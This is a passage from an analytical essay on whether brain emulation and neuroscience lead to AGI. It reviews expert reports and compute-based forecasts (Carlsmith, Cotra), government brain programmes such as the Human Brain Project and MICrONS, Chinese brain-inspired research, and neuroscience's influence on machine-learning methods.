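Outside the surveys, several expert groups have written broader assessments of AI. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel about every five years. Its 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, lists neuromorphic computing among active areas of research, but as a way to make hardware more efficient. The 2021 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, discusses how far scientists have got in understanding human intelligence. This is closer to brain simulation, but emulation is supposed to work without that understanding.

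*AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, names three routes to AGI: larger language models, new AI functions that can work together, and better underlying technology such as chips, data centres and energy. It opens with the brain's 86 billion neurons and the unsolved puzzles of dreams and memory to convey how complicated the brain is, not to suggest copying it. The 18 functions it lists include reasoning, planning and memory. It compares the amount of text a language model can consider at once with short-term memory, and mentions a system modelled on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Neuromorphic computing appears once, in a list of possible hardware.

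In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report, *Future of AI Research*, with one chapter on AI and cognitive science and another on AGI. The panel also surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't show support for brain emulation, since someone who doubts scaling might prefer logical reasoning, robots that learn by acting, or a method nobody has invented yet.

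The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can do many different tasks. A detailed comparison of possible routes to AGI would have been outside its scope.

| Year | Authors | Question | Place given to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | AI Impacts and colleagues | When will machines outperform people, and with what effects? | Omitted, as there was no question about routes |
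| 2016 | AI100 panel | How could AI change life in a North American city by 2030? | In passing, as a model for hardware |
| 2021 | AI100 panel | How has AI developed, and what are its promise and dangers? | In passing, through the study of human intelligence |
| 2024 | Maykish and colleagues | Which trends will lead to AGI? | In passing, as a comparison and a model for hardware |
| 2025 | AAAI panel | Where is AI research going? | In passing, through cognitive science |
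| 2026 | International AI Safety Report | What can general-purpose AI do, what are its risks, and how can people manage them? | Emulation is outside the subject |
| 2026 | Sarma and colleagues | How reliable are AGI forecasts, and how should governments use them? | Emulation is an alternative route |

Only two groups in this table, RAND's and the Special Competitive Studies Project's, set out to compare forecasts of AGI or routes to it. The others are evidence of what AI experts considered worth discussing, and weaker evidence of what they considered possible.

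### RAND and the date 2064

Sarma and colleagues cover expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation in their main chapters. In the appendix, they give two reasons to keep watching brain emulation. It faces different bottlenecks from machine learning, so it might continue if machine learning stalled. Its milestones, such as scan resolution and simulation speed, are also easier to measure, whereas AI researchers disagree about what their benchmarks show.

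Both reasons have some force, but Sarma and colleagues go too far when they call emulation independent of advances in machine learning. Automated tracing of neurons depends on machine learning, so a slowdown in AI research would probably slow brain mapping too. The proposed milestones also require only a certain resolution and speed, and omit the hardest part, which is making the model behave correctly.

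The 2014 model, which Sandberg published alone, gives emulation about a 50% chance by 2064. Sarma and colleagues attribute this estimate to the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, possibly because the model drew on the roadmap's estimates.

RAND also left out Sandberg's condition that the 50% chance of emulation before 2064 applied only "if it ever arrives". Without that condition, the chance by that date in his model was about 40%.

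Large language models wrote most of the first draft of RAND's review. Sarma and colleagues disclose this prominently, and say that the models sometimes invented references or cited the wrong version of a paper. Each co-author then checked every reference. They missed the mistake about 2064, though nobody outside the team can tell whether a model or a person introduced it. Sarma and colleagues also make an error about the AI Impacts surveys. They say that the full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions included "Think feasibility, not adoption". Neither mistake affects RAND's main advice, which is to prepare for a range of dates, but both are good reasons to check its account of emulation against the original papers.

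### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters can use the brain to forecast AI without expecting anyone to copy a brain. They reason that the brain proves a certain amount of computation is enough for human intelligence. If they can estimate that amount, they can ask when computers will match it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an influential estimate of this sort in 1998. He judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in a human retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar comparisons. A single high-end GPU now performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, but that speed alone is not enough for human-level AI. As Sarma and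 colleagues point out, later experience suggests that algorithms, data and training methods also matter.

Joseph Carlsmith made a much more thorough estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second would be needed at below 10%.

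One of his methods multiplies three quantities:

FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. The low values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷.

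Another method derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the minimum set by Landauer's principle. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. To turn this into a limit on FLOP, Carlsmith had to assume that each operation the brain performs erases at least one bit. The limit is far above his central estimate, so it mainly helps to rule out extremely high values.

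Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks rather than to reproduce the brain. The 2008 roadmap puts an emulation with simple spiking neurons at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and one with detailed electrical compartments at 10²². Much of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate arises because the roadmap's emulations update every connection about a thousand times a second, whereas Carlsmith counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less. A program that works differently from the brain might also do the same tasks with fewer operations than the brain uses, but an emulation can't.

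The main scientific objection is that nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry counts as computation. An estimate of 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse may be far too low if the branches of a neuron do complicated processing before it fires, but even 10¹³ FLOP per second may be too high for the whole brain if much of its activity is redundant. Carlsmith's range reflects this uncertainty, and resolving it would require knowledge about neurons that emulation also lacks.

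### Cotra's biological anchors

Knowing how much computing power an adult brain uses is not enough to forecast AI, because an AI also has to learn. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra then lowered the estimate for later years to allow for better algorithms, and looked for the year when a project could afford the training. The calculation resembles Sandberg's comparison of computing power and requirements, but Cotra's requirement is for training an artificial network instead of running a copy of a brain.

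She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, because nobody knew which was most relevant.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours | 30% |
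| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after days or longer | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The network anchors received most of the weight. In these anchors, the FLOP needed for training is roughly F × H × N, where F is the FLOP per second needed to run the network, H is the number of seconds it must act before it gets useful feedback, and N is the number of examples it must learn from. Suppose a network runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁵ examples. If each example takes one second, training takes 10³¹ FLOP. If each takes an hour, the total rises 3,600-fold, to about 4 × 10³⁴. H is short for learning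 to finish a sentence, but it may be months for learning to run a company, because the results of a decision can take that long to appear. The brain informs only part of this calculation, since the estimate of N comes from experience with artificial networks, which usually need many more examples than people do.

Cotra's original median was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues, citing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander, report that critics argued the anchors might not measure the relevant computation and that a better algorithm could make them obsolete. For example, natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, so the total computation in the evolution anchor may be a poor guide to what a deliberate designer needs. Defenders can reply that the method makes its assumptions explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the date moves.

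Small changes to the inputs can move that date by decades, but the effect depends on how fast computing grows. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second covers a factor of 10,000. If the computing a project can afford doubles every two and a half years, growing from the bottom of that range to the top takes 33 years. Sarma and colleagues cite data from the research institute Epoch AI showing that the computing used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold a year, the same growth takes only six years. Even growth by a factor of 10¹⁷, the difference between the lifetime and evolution anchors, would take about 26 years at that rate, though investment and electricity supply could not keep growing so fast for that long.

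In 2022 Cotra moved her median to around 2040. Sarma and colleagues attribute the change to faster progress in algorithms and larger training runs than she had expected. They also cite a 2025 update of the model that used newer trends and gave a date around 2030. Both revisions moved the forecast earlier without any new discovery about the brain.

Some newer forecasts don't use estimates of how many operations a brain performs. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" estimates the computing needed from how the performance of artificial networks improves with scale, and gave a median of about 2033 in March 2026. Others measure progress by how long the tasks AI can do would take a skilled person. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in April and May 2026 when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight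 hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predictions) by 2028.

### More computing than a human lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with actual AI systems. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain would perform

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

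Published estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. By these estimates, training GPT-4 took 20 times as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years, and training Grok 4 took 500 times as much.

Those ratios depend entirely on the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's FLOP per second | Total over 30 years | GPT-4 training | Grok 4 training |
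|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, Carlsmith's low value | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵, his central estimate | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷, his high value | 10²⁶ | One fifth | 5 times as much |
| 10¹⁸, the roadmap's spiking neurons | 10²⁷ | One fiftieth | Half |
| 10²², the roadmap's detailed neurons | 10³¹ | One 500,000th | One 20,000th |

Whether AI has passed the brain's lifetime computation therefore depends on which row of the table one uses. The central estimate is 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 was trained with far more than that and still couldn't do most human jobs, so that much computation, combined with the training methods of 2023, does not automatically produce human-level AI. This is a modest result, since Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight.

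Passing the anchor doesn't show that either system was more intelligent than a person or learned more efficiently. A large language model is trained on far more words than any child hears, and a child's brain starts with a structure that evolution has shaped. Learning from sight, touch and movement may also require different computation from predicting text. Passing the anchor also doesn't show that computing power has stopped mattering, because a model could have enough in total and use it badly.

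The comparison has almost no bearing on when emulation will work. An emulator copies the results of a lifetime's learning from a scan, so it doesn't need to repeat that learning. A company could use 500 lifetimes' worth of computing on language models and be no closer to measuring the strength of a synapse.

### Why emulation lost its place

No survey shows whether experts changed their minds about emulation. AI Impacts did not ask about approaches, so there is no later figure to compare with the 29% who chose emulation in 2012–13. The surveys also sampled different people. In the earlier one, nearly half of the AGI conference group chose emulation, but none of the most-cited AI authors did. AI Impacts recruited authors from leading machine-learning conferences, who probably had more in common with the most-cited authors. If it had asked them about emulation in 2016, the share choosing it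 could have been close to zero even if no one had changed their mind.

The question disappeared before large language models existed, so their success can't explain why it was dropped. But deep learning was already doing well by 2016. In that year's survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% said the first half. Because deep learning was working, there was less reason to ask whether a completely different method would be needed.

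The later success of deep learning better explains why emulation now seems too slow. In Sandberg's model, the median date for emulation is 2064, assuming it ever arrives. In 2016, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, three years before that date. By the end of 2024, they expected it by 2042, 22 years before emulation. Nearly all of the change came after 2022, and the largest shift followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The comparison is crude, and it starts from an unusually late date for HLMI, since the 2012–13 survey had a median of 2040, using an easier definition.

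Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the recent shift is partly an illusion. Studies of older predictions found that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the prediction. The latest AI Impacts date, 18 years away, fits this pattern. But the 2016 date was 45 years away, so the respondents as a group can't always have followed it. Rapid improvement in the systems they were using seems a more likely reason for the date to move so far in two years.

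Slow progress in brain science also matters, but mostly because other approaches to AI have advanced faster. Researchers have mapped fly connectomes but still have no faithful emulation of any animal. This is unsurprising under Sandberg's assumptions, which made human emulation before 2040 very unlikely. Emulation could have fallen far behind other approaches even while keeping to the schedule its supporters expected in 2014.

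## Have government brain programmes been a route to AI?

Government brain programmes have given neuroscientists maps, recordings, software and experimental computers, but none has yet produced a method that leading AI systems are known to depend on. Of the large Western programmes, only the American MICrONS had better machine learning as its main goal. Its clearest published result was an image classifier that was more accurate on noisy images, and other researchers later achieved much the same improvement without any brain data.

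| Programme | Promise for AI | Funding | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain (Switzerland, 2005–2024) | Little directly, since the aim was to simulate brain tissue | Mostly from the Swiss government | Simulation software |
| Human Brain Project (EU, 2013–2023) | Computers modelled on the brain | €607 million of a promised €1 billion | Neuromorphic hardware and robotics tools |
| MICrONS (US, from 2016) | Algorithms that learn from a few examples, as people do | $100 million at launch | An image classifier more resistant to noise |
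| NIH BRAIN Initiative (US, from 2014) | No separate AI goal until 2025 | $321 million in 2025 | Data and tools, with a NeuroAI programme just starting |
| Brain-inspired research in China | A path to general AI beside language models | Unclear | Research prototypes |

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer. He planned to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail, beginning with a rat's cortex. By 2009 he was promising a detailed computer model of the human brain, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*.

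The project's best-known result, published in the journal *Cell* in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in less than a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. Markram's team used software to place the synapses according to statistical rules about where the branches of different cell types meet, rather than mapping them. The result was therefore a simulation of typical tissue, not an emulation of any particular rat. It reproduced some patterns of activity known from experiments, but it had no task to learn, so it could show very little about intelligence. Blue Brain ended in December 2024.

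Markram took the same ambition to the European Union, which chose his Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of its largest research investments. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, he said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The project's most direct link to AI was its plan for computers modelled on the brain. Many neuroscientists thought the simulation goal was far-fetched, but Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubted that the project would have been funded without a goal like that.

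The dispute became public in 2014. Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut a large part of the project's research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and attention. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. More than 150 scientists then signed a letter asking the European Commission to reconsider the project before its next round of funding. They said it was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. Markram said the dispute arose because some neuroscientists weren't ready to unite behind a single vision.

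An independent committee largely agreed with the protesters. It told the project to state its scientific goals more clearly and to bring cognitive neuroscience back into the core programme. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body. Under its new leadership, the project concentrated on building shared tools and no longer measured its success by whether it could simulate a whole human brain. It launched six computing platforms in 2016 and later combined their technologies into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data and simulation software.

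Much of what followed was useful neuroscience. Researchers produced three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain structures and a model of part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A clinical trial recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether models built from their own brain scans could help surgeons find where seizures begin. These models, which the project calls "digital twins", coarsely simulate how activity spreads between brain regions and have no human abilities.

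The project's most substantial product for AI was neuromorphic hardware. It supported SpiNNaker, a machine in Manchester that links about a million small processors exchanging spike-like messages, and BrainScaleS, a system in Heidelberg whose circuits physically imitate neurons. Both are valuable for research, but AI companies still train their leading models on GPUs and similar chips. The project's branches were also poorly connected. Viktor Jirsa, a member of the project's board, said in 2023 that its robotics work still had no link to its clinical work.

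Scientists have judged the Human Brain Project's results very differently. In the European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), five outside scientists praise "remarkable advances" in neuromorphic computing, robotics and AI. In a passage quoted in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, they also say that the project linked brain research with AI and showed the advantages of brain-inspired algorithms. But in the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who signed the 2014 letter and left the project, said that ten years of work should have produced a conceptual breakthrough and had not. Yves Frégnac, who stayed in the project, said he could see only "bits of the brain".

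These judgements are compatible, because the panel mostly credited the project with the tools and collaborations it built, while the critics judged it against its original promise. Neither judgement offers much support for government brain programmes as a route to AI. Even if a brain-inspired algorithm has advantages in a research project, much more evidence is needed to show that AI developers should switch to it, and the panel named no case in its praise where they have.

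### What MICrONS set out to do

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, took nearly the opposite approach with its MICrONS programme. It wanted researchers to measure a small piece of cortex first, and then work out what algorithms it used. An early version of the programme's web page, IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, promised to "revolutionize machine learning". It said the new algorithms should learn a category from a single example, sort unlabelled data into groups, and break a complicated scene down into its objects, all at close to human level.

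In 2016, IARPA committed $100 million to a programme in which three teams each had to combine brain recording, mapping and machine learning. The teams' contracts included $18.7 million for the Allen Institute (2016) and $12 million for computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University.

In Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, explained why AI designers might need such data. Theorists already had broad ideas about how the brain works. One was that it perceives through "analysis by synthesis", guessing what is in the world and checking the guess against sensory input. A programmer turning such an idea into software has to make millions of smaller choices, and most combinations work badly. Vogelstein hoped measurements of real cortex would rule out most of them.

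That argument is sensible if researchers can read the relevant choices from the data. Doing so is harder if the choices concern synaptic strengths or learning rules, which a wiring map mostly leaves out. The mathematician David Mumford, who was not part of the programme but had supervised one of its team leaders, saw this difficulty at the start. He expected the recordings to bring real progress in neuroscience but was more sceptical about applying the findings to artificial networks.

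### The algorithm that reached machine learning

IARPA's later summary, *MICrONS*, claims that in mid-2019 the programme gave the first proof of concept that a "neurally informed algorithm" could outperform the state of the art. It also says that by the end of the programme the teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that were more robust to noise. The summary does not name the algorithms. The closest match among published papers is *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), which IARPA funded and which came largely from one of the three MICrONS teams.

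Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grey photographs for half a second each while recording thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They then measured how similar the pattern of activity was for each pair of photographs, and trained an image classifier to find the same pairs similar. The classifier had to minimise a total error L:

L = L_task + α × [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

L_task is the ordinary error in naming what a picture shows. S_network measures how similarly the network represents two pictures, on a scale from −1 to 1, S_mouse measures the same for the mouse, and α sets the weight given to matching the mouse. The arctanh function stretches the scale near its two ends. If a pair has a similarity of 0.5 for the mouse but 0.1 for the network, the bracket squared is about 0.20. If training raises the network's similarity to 0.4, that falls to about 0.016, so the penalty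 shrinks as the network's similarities approach the mouse's.

At the highest level of random noise, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network of the same design. Networks trained to match shuffled similarities, or similarities from another artificial network, also improved, but by less. Raw recordings didn't give the same gain, so Li and colleagues first had to clean up the data with another neural network trained to predict the neurons' responses.

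The results were weaker for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture chosen to make a classifier fail. The smallest change that fooled an ordinary network had a median size of 0.0025, measured by the most altered pixel. Matching the mouse raised this to 0.0034, but matching shuffled similarities raised it to 0.003, so roughly half of the improvement had nothing to do with how mice see. The best existing defence, which trains a network on attacks, is more specialised and takes more computation, but it reached 0.029, more than eight times the figure for matching the mouse. If mouse matching is the algorithm that IARPA had in mind, it beat the state of the art only in a narrow sense, because the noise tests compared it with ordinary and control networks and not with the best methods for resisting noise.

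Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, then asked whether the mouse data were necessary. They found that pictures with similar responses in the model of the mouse's visual cortex usually have similar pixels too. The two kinds of similarity had a correlation of 0.83. So they kept the formula but replaced the mouse-based similarities with targets computed from pixels. The target was close to 1 for pairs with a pixel similarity above a threshold, typically 0.8, close to −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for pairs in between. The resulting networks resisted noise and several kinds of attack about as well as those trained with mouse data. Both methods failed against the SimBA attack, which suggests that they work in much the same way.

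One could count this as a success for neuroscience. Li and colleagues had said they hoped to understand why their method worked, so that engineers could use the principle without making recordings, and Attias and colleagues found a version that needs no recordings. A less flattering reading is that the principle is simple enough for someone to have found it by looking only at pictures. The original method used the activity of neurons rather than a connectome, and the wiring map that made MICrONS famous came later.

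### What the 2025 papers reported

MICrONS was far more successful at producing data than AI. It mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and recorded its neural activity. The ten papers based on this work, published in April 2025, took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings. Researchers identified cell types from their shape and connections, mapped how inhibitory neurons choose their targets, and studied how the cortex combines information from different parts of a scene. None of the findings it lists is a new machine-learning algorithm. However, the neuron-tracing tools the programme developed helped other teams map the whole fly brain.

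The result with the most obvious bearing on AI is that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, both within and between areas of the mouse visual cortex. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) describe this wiring rule in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. Neuroscientists already knew that it held at least over short distances. To test it more widely, Ding and colleagues took 148 neurons whose axons people had carefully proofread, and compared their partners with cells that they passed within 5 micrometres of without forming a synapse. The partners' responses were more similar to those of the 148 neurons. Having the same position in the field of view didn't help to predict a synapse once the researchers had allowed for how close the axons and dendrites came.

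They then trained recurrent artificial networks, whose units feed back into each other, on a simple classification task. The networks developed the same rule by themselves and to a similar degree. Removing connections between similar units hurt performance more than removing random connections. This is good evidence that the rule is useful, but engineers have little reason to copy it from a brain, since ordinary training already produces it.

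Another of the papers, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describes a large artificial network trained on recordings from mice and used to study how a neuron's activity relates to its structure. Ding and colleagues relied on similar software to estimate what each neuron responds to. So machine learning was already essential for analysing the MICrONS data, though the data had contributed much less to machine learning.

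John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is more positive. In the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, he asks whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns, and says the answer is now "closer to 'yes'", mainly because he expects that the new work will probably inform AI models. It may, since the full data have been available for only a short time and scientists will study them for years. But his answer is generous as a verdict on the original programme, which produced none of the three abilities IARPA promised. Meanwhile, language and image models have learned to handle new tasks from a few examples by training on enormous datasets.

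### The plans of the NIH BRAIN Initiative

MICrONS was part of the BRAIN Initiative that President Obama announced in 2013, but NIH's share had different aims. Its first plan, *BRAIN 2025* (2014), set seven priorities, including mapping circuits at several scales, recording neurons in action, and developing theories and models. AI was not one of the seven. The planners wanted better tools for studying the brain and, eventually, for treating its diseases. A 2019 review, *The BRAIN Initiative 2.0*, kept that emphasis and suggested a complete connectome of the mouse brain as one of several large projects.

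That suggestion led to the BRAIN CONNECTS programme, which began in 2023 and also built on the methods of MICrONS. Ngai says it aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain.

AI became a priority of its own only in August 2025, when the NIH BRAIN Initiative's ten-year roadmap, *Inventing the Future* (2025), named NeuroAI as one of four areas for growth. The other three are a shared store of knowledge, precise treatments for faulty circuits, and human neuroscience. Connectomes belong to the store of knowledge, and the roadmap has no goal of simulating a whole brain.

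The NeuroAI plan begins with two years of small grants and data competitions. Researchers would then spend three years refining the most promising ideas and five years scaling them up, with a focus on health. NIH mentions brain-like AI models, but the products it describes include medical devices that adapt to their users and computers that use less energy. NIH also acknowledges in the roadmap that few frameworks exist for turning biological mechanisms into computational principles that engineers can use, although MICrONS had set out to do this nine years earlier.

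The initiative's shrinking budget is another limit. It fell from $680 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, largely because special funding under a 2016 law was running out. The roadmap gives no figure for NeuroAI's share. NIH is a health agency and has good reasons to spend most of its budget on patients. So a government that wanted AI from brain research would probably have to fund it elsewhere.

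### China's other paths to general AI

Some influential scientists in China say openly that brain-inspired research could lead to general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects their statements and papers, along with government plans. It argues that China is pursuing several routes at once, while American companies have focused almost entirely on language models.

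Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, thinks general AI will need to combine three approaches: models trained on large amounts of data, systems that learn by acting in the world, and brain emulation. Hannas and colleagues say his academy has a major stake in emulation, and its researchers published a simulation of the *C. elegans* nervous system, body and surroundings in 2024. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, is building a general AI platform from spiking networks and believes only systems that mirror the brain's structure and evolution will be truly beneficial. Xu Bo, who directs the same institute, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming have suggested improving backpropagation, or replacing it, with learning rules closer to those of real synapses.

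Others in the study criticise language models but don't want to copy the brain. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that making existing models larger can't produce general AI, and he instead wants a system that has its own values and can set itself tasks. Tang Jie, the founder of the language-model company Zhipu, thinks studying the brain may offer inspiration but that general AI need not work the same way. Counting all of these people as supporters of a brain-based route would greatly exaggerate its following.

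There is less evidence that the Chinese state prioritises brain-inspired AI than that these scientists do. Beijing's city government issued a plan for general AI in May 2023, and four of the five items in its technology section concern large language models. The fifth, on "new paths", lists brain-inspired AI alongside robots and systems that make their own decisions. The plan does call for research on how neurons connect and encode information, to inspire new artificial networks. At the national level, the study quotes Wu Zhaohui, vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said in March 2024 that China should explore general AI in multiple ways. The examples it gives from his remarks do not include brain-inspired AI.

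Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers on general AI and language models. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic, and had an expert choose 24 of the rest as examples of work on the weaknesses of language models. Only three of the 24 are described in their titles as brain-inspired, and all three come from the groups of Zeng and Xu. This doesn't show how common brain-inspired work is in China, because the list was hand-picked and the search terms may have missed brain research that never mentions language models. Hannas and colleagues also don't compare this work with work in the United States or report what China spends on it.

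The authors warn that state backing for alternatives could repeat China's success with solar panels. The comparison is weak. Solar panels already worked when China invested in them, and the main task was to make them cheaper, whereas nobody has shown that brain-inspired methods can produce general AI. One author, the neuroscientist Maximilian Riesenhuber, works on neuromorphic AI, so he knows the field well but has some stake in the recommendation to fund more of it.

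China's national brain project is firmer evidence of commitment. It started in 2021 with a reported budget of about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) for its first five years, and it includes brain-inspired computing. The money also pays for basic neuroscience and research on brain diseases, so only part of it counts as spending on AI.

More recent signs suggest that brain-inspired research is a supplement to language models. In September 2025 a team at the Institute of Automation that included Xu released SpikingBrain, a pair of models that encode some of their signals as spikes to save energy. The team converted an existing language model from Alibaba rather than starting from a brain map or from scratch. A month later the Communist Party published its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. Their list of future industries includes robots and other embodied AI, and brain–computer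 interfaces, which connect living brains to machines, but not brain-inspired AI.

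## Has neuroscience shaped the machine learning that works?

Neuroscience gave machine learning its basic unit, the artificial neuron, and much of the layout of the first networks that recognised images well. Its contribution to later methods is smaller and harder to establish. Throughout, it supplied general findings, never a wiring map. Experts disagree about this record. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, write that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction".

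| Method | What engineers took | Level of detail | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron, 1943 | Units that combine inputs and fire past a threshold | A highly simplified cell | Neuroscience to AI |
| Convolutional network, 1980 | Local filters and pooling, in layers | Responses of single cells | Neuroscience to AI, then back |
| Temporal-difference learning, 1980s | The problem of learning to predict reward | Animal behaviour | Psychology to AI, then to neuroscience |
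| Experience replay in game-playing networks, 2015 | Relearning from stored experience | A theory of two memory systems | Both ways |
| Attention in translation and transformers, from 2014 | At most, the idea of selecting what is relevant | An analogy | Unclear |

### The artificial neuron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logic gate that fires or stays silent depending on its inputs. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron could also learn, by adjusting its connections in response to feedback. The units in today's networks descend from these models, and *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 paper by Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues at DeepMind, reasonably places the origins of deep learning in neuroscience. But these units leave out nearly everything about a real neuron. Shimon Ullman, writing in *Science*, calls deep networks a "highly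 reductionist approach to model cortical circuitry".

The algorithm that trains these networks, backpropagation, did not come from observing brains. Hassabis and colleagues credit a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with first seeing its importance for intelligence, but many researchers long thought the brain could not use it. It seems to require feedback connections that exactly mirror the forward ones. Each connection also needs information about errors many layers away, whereas a real synapse changes mainly according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. AI researchers later looked for ways the brain could do something similar. They showed that fixed, random feedback connections can be enough, and found learning rules that approximate backpropagation using local information.

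### From cortical cells to convolution

Convolutional networks are the best example of a specific finding about the brain that became a working technique. Beginning in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple respond to light in one small patch of the visual field. Light in part of the patch excites the cell and light next to that part inhibits it, so a bright bar in the right place has a strong effect. Complex cells pool these signals, which lets them respond to the same pattern over a wider area.

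In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network, the neocognitron, with layers modelled on these cells. To see how it works, take a single row of pixels with brightness x and let an artificial simple cell look at three neighbours. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero:

y(i) = max(0, w₁x(i−1) + w₂x(i) + w₃x(i+1))

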